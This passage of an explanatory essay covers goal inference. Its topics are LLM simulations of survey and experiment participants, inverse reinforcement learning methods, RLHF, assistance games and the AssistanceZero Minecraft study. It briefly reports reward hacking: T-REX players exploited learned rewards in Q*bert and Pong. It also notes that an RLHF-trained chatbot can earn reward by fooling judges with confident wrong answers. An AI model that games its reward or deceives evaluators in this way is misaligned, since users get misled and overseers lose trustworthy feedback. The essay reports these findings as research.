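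The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, often in a passage about something else. For about four in ten more, the model could infer the answer from the interview. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A bullet-point summary of the interview did nearly as well as the full transcript (68.7% against 69.4%), so how participants speak seems to matter little. Deleting four fifths of the transcript at random lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

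So a capable model can learn a lot about a particular person from a modest amount of conversation. But the normalised score counts all of a person's inconsistency as noise. The smoker might say in one survey that she intends to quit this year and, two weeks later, say in another that she doesn't. She might have misread the question, changed her mind, or be divided about smoking. The simulation loses no marks for missing her second answer in any of these cases, but someone trying to work out what she wants would need to know which explanation was right.

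Other tests of individual prediction have been less encouraging. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that result for reactions to social media posts. Some comparisons also seem to be about individuals when they aren't. The economist Erzo Luttmer and his co-authors found that a language model's choices over a set of stories predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did. A model can do this without knowing anything about the person. If 70% of people prefer one story, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a model that always picks the popular story agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

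### Groups and experiments

Averages are easier to predict, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (August 2026), predictions by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correlated at 0.71 and 0.85 with the average scores 600 people gave to items on personality questionnaires. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real scores had a perfect linear relationship, and 0 that they had none. The researchers cautioned that the results give no information about differences between individuals.

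Even for groups, an AI model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple baseline. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop against European surveys. It measured error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the forecast to match the survey (total variation distance). On questions kept out of training, the model's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using demographic facts and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole. All three forecasts are fairly accurate, mainly because groups within a country don't differ much on most questions.

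Predicting how groups differ is a harder test. On a set of opinion questions from survey families it had trained on, the small model got the direction of a group's difference right 84.3% of the time, with a forecast of no difference counted as half right. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9%, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 80.9%, and the demographic statistical model scored 76.8%. So a bigger general model isn't automatically better at this, although both Claude models beat the small one on entirely new questions.

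Forecasting an experiment means predicting how a group would respond to a change in its situation. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, ask everyone the same question, and measure a message's effect as the difference between the groups' average answers. The team described imaginary participants to GPT-4, showed it the same messages, and asked how each participant would answer. The difference between the simulated groups' average answers was GPT-4's forecast of the effect.

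Across 476 effects, GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as people's forecasts did. GPT-4 might have read about some of the experiments during training, so the team separately analysed those that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. The correlation stayed high for these, which makes it hard to attribute the result to memorization.

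*Nature* published a later version in July 2026, with a slightly different count of 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4's forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects. Forecasts can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages raise support for a policy by one, two and three percentage points, forecasts of two, four and six points correlate perfectly with the real effects. A campaigner could use those forecasts to choose the most effective message, but not to judge whether any of the messages was worth the cost of printing.

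Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz. Bickley reports that averaging the human and machine forecasts still gave better results than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. GPT-4's forecasts were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others.

Park and colleagues found much worse exaggeration in their revised study, where they repeated five published experiments with their participants and with the simulations. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92 for simulations built from interviews and surveys, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. With demographic facts alone, they were 8.2 times too large. Part of the reason is that the team measured an effect by dividing the difference between two groups'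 averages by how much individuals vary, and simulated people vary less than real ones. If they varied half as much, the measured effect would double even if the model had predicted both averages correctly.

### Questions that nobody has asked before

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies not used in training, the best model matched the spread of human answers 36% more closely than before fine-tuning. This fits the learning argument well, because training on some experiments improved forecasts for others.

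The other result concerns strategy games and comes from a study abstract reprinted in National Affairs. Researchers built simulated players from human play in a few "seed" games, then had people play 1,500 games drawn at random from a large family of related ones. The random draw meant the researchers couldn't choose games that suited their method. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than standard game theory, a psychological model in which players reason only a few steps ahead, or language models without the seed data. On a few separate, novel games, the simulated players did better than the most relevant published data on people.

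Both studies used new cases of a kind that the researchers already knew how to describe. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) criticises the common practice of showing that a model reproduces human results in one setting and then treating it as a stand-in for people in a related one. For instance, some have reasoned that a model which reproduces the main effects in trust games can be used to study human trust in general. But in a trust game strangers exchange money, and trust in general also includes things like leaving a child with a neighbour. A model's success in trust games is some evidence about how well it predicts trust in general, but it doesn't show how large the error will be.

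In its abstract, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* more bluntly calls replacing human respondents with simulated ones unreliable. The paper mainly studies how to use model predictions alongside human answers. With some human answers, researchers can measure the model's error and correct for it. This works for any question researchers can still ask people, which excludes the most worrying cases from the previous section, such as a technology that would change what people are able to judge.

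### Beliefs and goals

All of these scores compare a forecast with something a person did or said. To test whether a model can identify the goal behind an action, researchers need to know what the goal was. Psychologists invent characters so that they know the right answer. In a false-belief test, for example, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the reader must say where the owner will look for it. In a hinting test, a character says something like "It's getting stuffy in here" and the reader must say what she wants.

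*Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a study that compared three language models with 1,907 people on tests of social understanding. Each model took the tests in 15 separate sessions. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining "strange stories", in which characters lie, bluff or joke. It did as well as people on false beliefs. It did worse only on faux pas, where a character says something hurtful without knowing it, partly because it avoided committing to an explanation. When the researchers asked which explanation was likelier, it usually chose the right one. The paper also describes a study in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence. The human average was 56%, but that figure came from the earlier studies that validated the tests.

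The hinting result comes closest to what an assistant needs. A user who says the room is stuffy may want a window opened without saying so, and GPT-4 could name such unstated goals as well as people could. This result is strong evidence that GPT-4 can do a narrow kind of goal inference, where any competent listener would recognise the goal.

A psychologist writes a hinting story so that readers will agree on the answer, and leaves out the character's mixed feelings and her history of opening windows and regretting it. A writer who put the smoker into a test would have to decide whether she really wanted to quit, then include enough clues for readers to tell. Nobody has made that decision about the real woman. Researchers could score the model against her own account, but that would only test whether it predicts what she says.

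### Where accuracy drops

Predictions are less accurate when the effect of one influence depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, such as a warning label reducing purchases overall. It reproduced only 47% of the interactions, such as a label putting off occasional smokers but prompting heavy smokers to smoke. Helping a particular person often requires knowing about the interaction, because advice that works on average may be wrong for them.

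Forecasts are also less accurate outside surveys. taz reports that GPT-4's forecasts were much less accurate in the *Nature* paper's tests on 15 very large studies that included field experiments, though still about as good as experts' forecasts. Studies of this size usually test many ways of influencing the same behaviour, so knowing that some topics produce bigger effects than others doesn't help a forecaster. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a better result, with about 78% accuracy over 276 field experiments in economics. How good that is depends on how accurate it would be to always predict the most common outcome. The paper also examined the method's limits, including its accuracy on complex social issues.

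The clearest drop comes when money is at stake. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real payments. In one of them, the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The team put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between forecast and choice:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
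| The average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The participants' own choices, two weeks later | 0.21 |

The two-hour interview that closed half the gap on the survey did not help here. Simulations built from it ranked the players slightly less accurately than those built from demographic facts. A model fine-tuned on the participants' own responses reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Predicting the median choice for everyone can produce a lower error than predicting the average, because the median has the smallest total distance to the participants' choices.

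Park and colleagues trace the failure to simulated players who stay too close to the choice that earns the most money. More information about the person didn't reduce this error, though it roughly halved every other measured distortion. After fine-tuning, the simulated players made the opposite mistake and gave away too much. The researchers suggest that interviews capture the values people express, but not how those values turn into behaviour when acting on them means giving something up.

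That is a serious limitation for learning goals from what people say. The smoker's interview would contain her reasons for quitting, perhaps including her father's illness, and her plans for the money she'd save. A language model could use the interview to predict quite accurately what she would tell the next interviewer. But in the economic games, where researchers could compare what people said with what they did with their own money, the interviews did not improve the predictions.

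## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a goal?

Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for the reward function that best explains people's choices, instead of interviewing them about their values.

Suppose a man walks to a shop for fruit instead of taking cake from a table beside his desk. A program that imitates him learns to walk to the shop. If a colleague then puts a bowl of fruit next to the cake, the imitator has no example to follow and may still walk to the shop, but a program that has worked out that he wants fruit can take some from the bowl. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward function is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task, because a program can calculate a new policy from it whenever the environment changes.

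Such a program could also outdo him, for example by finding a shorter route to the shop. Both advantages depend on inferring a roughly correct reward function, and the earliest methods had trouble ruling out even absurd reward functions.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two of the methods need the demonstrator's whole policy, and the third needs only a limited set of recorded behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. In the notation introduced earlier, if the demonstrator takes action a in state s, then for every other available action b

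Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)] ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, b) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where both sums run over all next states s′, and V is the value of carrying on as the demonstrator does. The left side is the value of what the demonstrator did, and the right side is the value of doing something else first. The condition follows from the definition of an optimal policy, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

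An observer who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can calculate how often the demonstrator will pass through each state. Each side of every inequality is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the inequalities are linear. Computers can solve long lists of linear inequalities efficiently with a standard technique called linear programming.

The man's walk to the shop gives one inequality: the value of fruit, minus the cost of the walk, is at least the value of cake. This holds if fruit is worth 2, cake is worth 0 and the walk costs 1. It also holds if fruit is worth 200, or if all three numbers are zero. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

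Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing, from the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. This rule of thumb eliminates the all-zero answer, but the man may only slightly prefer fruit, and nothing he did shows that his preference is strong. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal his reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

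Assuming optimal behaviour also causes problems with real people. The smoker from the earlier sections buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten and walks on the tenth. If both actions are optimal in the same state, they must have equal value, so an observer would have to conclude either that she doesn't care whether she smokes or that the tenth morning differed in some way the record leaves out.

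### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir let the demonstrator make mistakes. They assume that people usually choose better actions over worse ones, and that the bigger the difference, the more reliably they do so. The rule is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

- P(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.
- Q(s, a) is the value of action a, as defined earlier, calculated with the reward function under consideration.
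- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action.

The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, so researchers often leave it out and write that P(a | s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). When β is 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. When β is large, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. In between, the worse a mistake is, the less often the demonstrator makes it. Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational, after a formula of the same form in physics.

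The rule gives the probability of each choice under any proposed reward function, so an observer can compare reward functions by Bayesian updating, as in the earlier example of the smoker and the coin. Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about the man with the cake. Under C, he values cake at 2 and fruit at 0, and under F, the values are reversed. The walk reduces his reward by 1 either way, β is 1, and the observer at first considers C and F equally likely. Then the man walks to the shop and chooses fruit.

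| | C: he wants cake | F: he wants fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking cake | 2 | 0 |
| Value of walking to get fruit | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Probability that he chooses fruit | e⁻¹ / (e² + e⁻¹) = 0.047 | e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.731 |
| Probability of the hypothesis before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after he chooses fruit | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last row comes from Bayes' theorem:

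P(F | fruit) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.047) = 0.94

If he had taken the cake instead, the probability of F would have fallen only to 0.22. Someone who wants fruit may take the cake to avoid the walk, but someone who wants cake has little reason to walk for fruit. A choice that takes effort is therefore better evidence of what the demonstrator wants.

The observer can now make predictions about situations the man has never faced. If someone puts fruit next to the cake, so he no longer has to walk, the two hypotheses together give a probability of 0.83 that he will take it. If the shop moves and the walk lowers his reward by 3, the probability falls to 0.25. The observer then expects him to eat cake but still thinks he would rather have fruit, so a helper who offered to go to the shop for him would probably be doing him a favour.

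These conclusions depend heavily on β. One choice of fruit raises the probability of F from 0.5 to only 0.55 when β = 0.1, but to above 0.999 when β = 3. The observer also had to know the penalty for the walk, which sets the scale of the other values.

Real problems have too many possible reward functions to list in a table. Ramachandran and Amir use a program that moves repeatedly from one reward function to a neighbouring one, spending more time on those that are more probable given the evidence, and then averages the ones it has visited. They prove that a machine can minimise its expected loss of reward, given its uncertainty, by planning as if this average were the true reward function. In the example, the average reward is 1.88 for fruit and 0.12 for cake.

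The researchers tested the method in randomly generated worlds with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator hadn't finished learning the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did, and policies calculated from those rewards lost less reward. This is encouraging because neither demonstrator's mistakes exactly followed the noisy-choice rule. But the researchers kept the first demonstrator reasonably close to optimal and let the second plan nearly far enough ahead to act optimally.

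The smoker is a harder case. She buys nine times as often as she walks on, so the rule implies that

β × [Q(buy) − Q(walk on)] = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If β is 1, buying is better for her by 2.2 units, and if β is 0.1, it is better by 22. Buying is the better choice for every positive β. An observer who uses this rule can treat the tenth morning as a slip but not the other nine, and so has already ruled out the possibility that she wants to quit and usually fails. To consider that possibility, the observer needs a different error model, such as the earlier one in which she acts against her goal on nine mornings out of ten.

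### Whole routes instead of single choices

A driver makes hundreds of choices on a journey, and applying the noisy-choice rule separately at each junction gives odd results. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road before separating. At A, the rule gives each road a probability of one half, so the first route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The percentages would be different on the return journey, although the routes are just as good.

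Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to the whole route instead:

P(route) is proportional to exp(total reward along the route)

The model gives three equally good routes a probability of one third each. It treats the reward for a stretch of road as a weighted sum of features, such as its length, its speed limit and whether the driver has to turn left to enter it. The program adjusts the weights until the routes it predicts have the same average features as the routes drivers took. Many probability distributions over routes would achieve this match, so the program uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the averages.

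The team collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as over 300,000 road segments and described routes by 22 features. The program learned the feature weights from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the remaining 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

| Method | Trips where the prediction matched at least 90% of the route |
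|---|---|
| Assume that drivers take the fastest route | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 46.6% |
| Noisy-choice rule at each junction | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 53.0% |

Learning what drivers care about gave clearly better route predictions than assuming that they only want to save time. The weights are easy to read, since the team could convert them into seconds. Each additional road segment counted as an extra 1.4 seconds, which penalised routes made up of many short roads. But the test measured only route predictions, and nobody checked the weights against what the drivers wanted. A driver who avoids a bridge out of habit produces the same records as one who dislikes it, so the program would give the bridge the same penalty in both cases.

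A learner that matches the demonstrator's average features will do as well as the demonstrator, even without knowing the true weights, provided that the reward really is a weighted sum of those features. For example, two drivers who average the same number of motorway miles, left turns and so on will average the same total reward, whatever weight each feature has. Abbeel and Ng (2004) acknowledged in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method might never recover the expert's reward function, but said its policy would perform nearly as well as the expert's.

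That is enough for a competent substitute driver, but it doesn't give the learner either advantage that IRL was supposed to have over imitation. If the roads change, a reward function that matched the old behaviour without capturing the driver's goals may lead to terrible routes. And the guarantee is only that the learner will do as well as the demonstrator, not better.

### The Atari test

In 2015, Cannell proposed a test of whether IRL could do better, in which an IRL system would infer the hidden score of Atari games from expert play. Christiano expected some improvement on plain copying, but he thought that existing methods, given unlimited data, would make the expert's most common move in each situation.

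His reasoning applies to any flexible reward function fitted with the noisy-choice rule. Suppose an expert in some position swerves left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The reward function that fits best gives left the higher value, so a program that maximises it swerves left every time. The program plays better than the expert if swerving right was an occasional slip, but if swerving left is a bad habit, it makes that mistake every time.

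Three years after Cannell's proposal, Tucker, Gleave and Russell at Berkeley tried something close to it. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) reported that no IRL method had yet reached human level on Atari games, although programs that received the score directly were beating humans on 70% of them. One difficulty is the amount of information on the screen. After standard processing, an Atari program receives 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for a demanding simulated robot in earlier IRL research.

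Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to tell the expert's moves from the program's, and its estimate of whether a move is the expert's serves as the reward. The other chooses the program's moves and learns to earn that reward. As the program's play becomes more like the expert's, the first network has to find subtler differences.

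The team gave the system recordings of eight games played by an expert program that had learned using the real score. In Catcher, a simple game where a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions of the system played about as well as the expert. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points and the IRL system scored far less. It seemed to have learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

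Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got much further by changing the data. They gave their system, T-REX, a set of poorly played demonstration games ranked from worst to best. T-REX then searched for a reward function that gave each game a higher total than those ranked below it. This rules out the all-zero reward, which gives every game the same total. If games with more broken bricks consistently rank higher, the system can infer that breaking bricks is good and then break more than any demonstrator did.

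For each Atari game, the team took 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs and ranked them by true score. They hid the on-screen score, trained the reward function, and then trained a new player to maximise it. The last column below gives the better result from two established methods that didn't use rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best method without rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
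| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and neither of the other methods did so in any. When the team used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best recording in three of five games. It did not do so in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge.

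So a program can infer a goal from poor attempts and then pursue it better than the people or programs that made those attempts. But this is an easier test than Cannell's. Someone had to know which attempts were better, and in the main experiment that information came from the score the program was supposed to infer. The demonstrators were also weak players, which left plenty of room for improvement.

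A program can score highly without having found the right goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted the true scores of games that were better than the demonstrations. The new player got its huge total by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily over the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones, because the better demonstrations had lasted longer.

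Brown and colleagues also replaced the true rankings with judgements from online workers, who watched pairs of demonstrations and said which was better. The workers' rankings agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games. This test is closer to teaching a machine a task that has no score.

### Comparing outputs

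The formula that T-REX uses to learn from rankings comes from an older statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two recorded games, then

P(B ranks above A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the noisy-choice rule again, with two actions ("pick A" and "pick B") and β set to 1. The demonstrator is the person comparing A and B. If B's total is one unit higher than A's, that person prefers B with probability 0.731, the same as for fruit under hypothesis F, where the two options also differed by one unit.

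Developers use the same idea to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Christiano helped to develop this approach, and in 2017 he and colleagues had people compare short clips of Atari play while a program was learning. According to Tucker and colleagues, the trained programs matched ones trained on the real score in most of the games and did better in one.

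Learning a reward from comparisons is therefore a form of IRL with simpler choices. The man choosing between cake and fruit has to plan a walk, and an observer can't interpret his choice without knowing how much he minds the walk. A judge comparing two finished responses doesn't have to plan or carry out anything. This removes one source of mistakes, because someone who can't play Breakout well can still see which of two games went better. It also lets a machine learn to do things that no person has demonstrated.

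The procedure, however, depends on judges who can recognise a good answer. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a medical question, one cautious and correct, the other confident and wrong in a way that a layperson wouldn't notice. If the judges prefer the second, the reward model will correctly learn their preference, and the chatbot will learn to sound confident. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that a machine can therefore earn more reward by fooling the judges than by helping them. They add that RLHF doesn't encourage a chatbot to stay unsure about what the user wants. It learns to give single responses that people rate highly, so it has little reason to ask a question first.

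### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues proposed a different arrangement, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a set of numbers θ that describes the person's goal. The person knows θ, and the machine starts with only a probability for each value that it could have. At every step both players act, and each wants to maximise the expected value of

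R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where Rₜ, the shared reward at step t, depends on the state, both players' actions and θ.

If a man is hungry, the machine earns reward when he eats, but it doesn't take on his desire for food. Finding out what he wants can increase its reward. Suppose it can fetch him one snack, worth 2 to him if it's the one he wants and 0 if it isn't, and that asking him first subtracts 0.2 for delay and annoyance. If the machine gives cake and fruit equal probability, guessing is worth 1 on average and asking is worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so it should ask. If it has already seen him walk to the shop for fruit, it gives fruit a probability of 0.94. Fetching fruit without asking is then worth 0.94 × 2 = 1.88 on average, so it should do that instead.

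In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game the person can also choose actions for what they teach the machine. The man might walk to the shop on the machine's first day, even though he's tired and would normally have settled for cake, so that the machine will bring him fruit for the rest of the year. This makes his behaviour more informative, as long as the machine interprets it as teaching.

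The machine's uncertainty has caused some confusion about the purpose of this research. *IRL in General Environments* is a short proposal for extending IRL beyond simplified worlds. In an online discussion of it, a researcher associated with Russell's centre at Berkeley complained of having to argue repeatedly against the idea that the centre's members plan to run IRL until it produces the one true utility function. The researcher thought the important point was that the machine acts while it's still uncertain. The proposal's author replied that being uncertain about a utility function means believing that one of the candidates is correct. He added that if several candidates fit all possible data equally well, a Bayesian machine will never become certain which is correct. Both points hold. An assistance game gives the machine a good reason to be careful while it can't tell two goals apart,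 but it doesn't supply the evidence to separate them.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

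An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. Even with several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then simulates sequences of actions and uses those predictions to estimate how many points each will earn. The assistant learns to predict the plan from simulated games in which the correct plan is available to the training program, so this part of goal inference becomes an ordinary supervised learning problem. This works because somebody can supply thousands of plans, but there is no similar collection of people's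 considered goals for correcting a machine's guesses about the smoker.

The assistant also needs simulated people to train with. The team tried eight models of a human player and compared their predictions with the actions of real players. The one that approximated the noisy-choice rule predicted worst, with a logarithmic penalty of about 12, compared with about 2 for models that imitated recordings of five people. The noisy-choice model also built 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players built 25%. The imitation models made more humanlike moves, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The team chose a hybrid that starts from imitation and adds some planning. It predicted people nearly as well as pure imitation and built at close to human speed.

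So the error model that most IRL research relies on described people badly, even in a task with a clear goal and no temptation. The assistants that practised with the two purely reward-maximising models, one of which was the noisy-choice model, were also the worst at helping the other simulated players.

With the hybrid as its partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. The team also trained an assistant to imitate a human expert helper, a method that resembles the first stage of training a chatbot. This assistant built only 3% of the house, and its partner still needed 241 actions. The team didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they thought was hard to apply here because a judge can't easily tell whether a single step to the left was helpful.

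Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated how helpful each was on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest itself. An assistant that only predicted the person's next move would have predicted that they would keep breaking blocks.

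This is good evidence that a machine can infer a detailed goal from someone's actions and help with it, when the goal is of a familiar kind and the person has it clearly in mind. In the study, participants could see the plan as a transparent outline on the screen. The game also gave the assistant an exact record of each player's actions. *IRL in General Environments* points out that IRL methods generally assume they have such a record, but a machine in the real world would have to extract it from raw observations. It would have to decide, for example, whether a smoker who slows down at the kiosk and then walks on has resisted a craving or only checked the time.

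Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, visible only to the simulated user. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Rewarding the assistant for the whole conversation would encourage it to ask questions early. For programming, θ could be a set of hidden tests that the finished code has to pass, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed. How well the assistant learned to help real users would still depend on how closely the simulated users resemble them, and on whether developers can write down what each user wants.

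## If you knew everything a person would do, would you know what they want?

The inverse reinforcement learning methods described so far use limited records of behaviour and limited computing power. Christiano's easy goal inference problem removes both limits. We are given a person's complete policy, a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what she wants.

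These terms are generous, since a rough answer will do and it doesn't have to be a reward function. The table also includes everything the smoker at the kiosk would say. It holds her answers to every possible question about smoking, whether someone asks her at breakfast, after a funeral, or at the end of a ten-year philosophy course. Her answers won't all agree, so whoever reads the table still has to decide which ones show what she wants and which show that she was tired, flattered or craving nicotine. Christiano thought the problem would still be very tough even in a simple toy world.

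### Why accuracy isn't enough

A machine with this table could imitate the smoker perfectly, so it would buy cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten. To serve her better than she serves herself, it has to act differently from her in some cases, so it needs information about which of her actions are mistakes. That information has to come from the error model, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

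Both earlier accounts of the smoker, that she wants to smoke and that she wants to quit, could reproduce the whole table. We therefore can't use predictive accuracy to choose between them, and there are no more data to collect.

Researchers could try to write the error model by hand, but Christiano doubts this would be easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success. By that standard, a woman who decides not to have children has made a mistake, even if she is happy with her decision.

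He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally. He doubts that these models will work for designing a city or running a company.

### The box labelled "utility function"

In the 2015 thread, Cannell's few hundred lines of code would describe a general agent with a model of the world, a planning procedure and a slot for a utility function. A learning system with unlimited computing power would search for the contents that best explained human behaviour, and engineers could then move the utility function into a more capable machine. He didn't think the built-in structure needed much care, because a nearly infinite and perfect dataset would determine almost everything.

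Christiano replied that this was the problem, because nothing would make the search put human values in the slot. He expected the simplest accurate model of a person to describe the many mental processes behind her behaviour, rather than an agent pursuing a goal. Such a model can fit Cannell's framework in form only. The slot contains a full model of the person, which predicts her next action and assigns a reward to it. The planner maximises this reward, so the prediction is correct. A more powerful machine with the same utility function would only copy her.

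Under the scoring rule from earlier, the data could strongly favour this trick. Suppose a tidy model with a sensible utility function predicts worse than the untidy model by 0.01 bits per decision. Over a million recorded decisions, its score would be 10,000 bits worse. Solomonoff's weighting favours short programs, but it would still rank the untidy model higher if that model's program were 9,000 bits longer.

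Cannell then wrote out the equations, which were essentially the earlier lines for Q, V and the best action. He saw that they multiply the world model's probabilities by the rewards, and conceded that either could substitute for the other. His example set the reward to 1 everywhere and moved everything else into the world model. That wouldn't quite work if the probabilities have to add up to 1, because every action would then be equally good. But the general point holds. For example, a man who leaves a cake on the table may prefer fruit, or he may love cake and believe this one is stale.

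His second version would limit the world model to the complexity of the cortex, which he thought did most of the brain's modelling. Engineers would first train the model separately, on data that included situations in which nobody acts, so that it learned about the world before it had to explain any choices. This should reduce the confusion between beliefs and wants, but it doesn't separate wants from planning. Even if we know everything the smoker believes, she could be a competent planner who wants to smoke or a poor one who wants to quit.

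Christiano worried that the method would need ever more complicated models of the brain. Cannell eventually agreed that IRL, taken to its limit, seemed to require reverse engineering the brain, which is a much bigger job than his first estimate suggested. Judging the finished agent by its results, as he preferred, doesn't avoid the problem, because outside games with a score, researchers would already need to know what someone wants.

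### Reversing a goal

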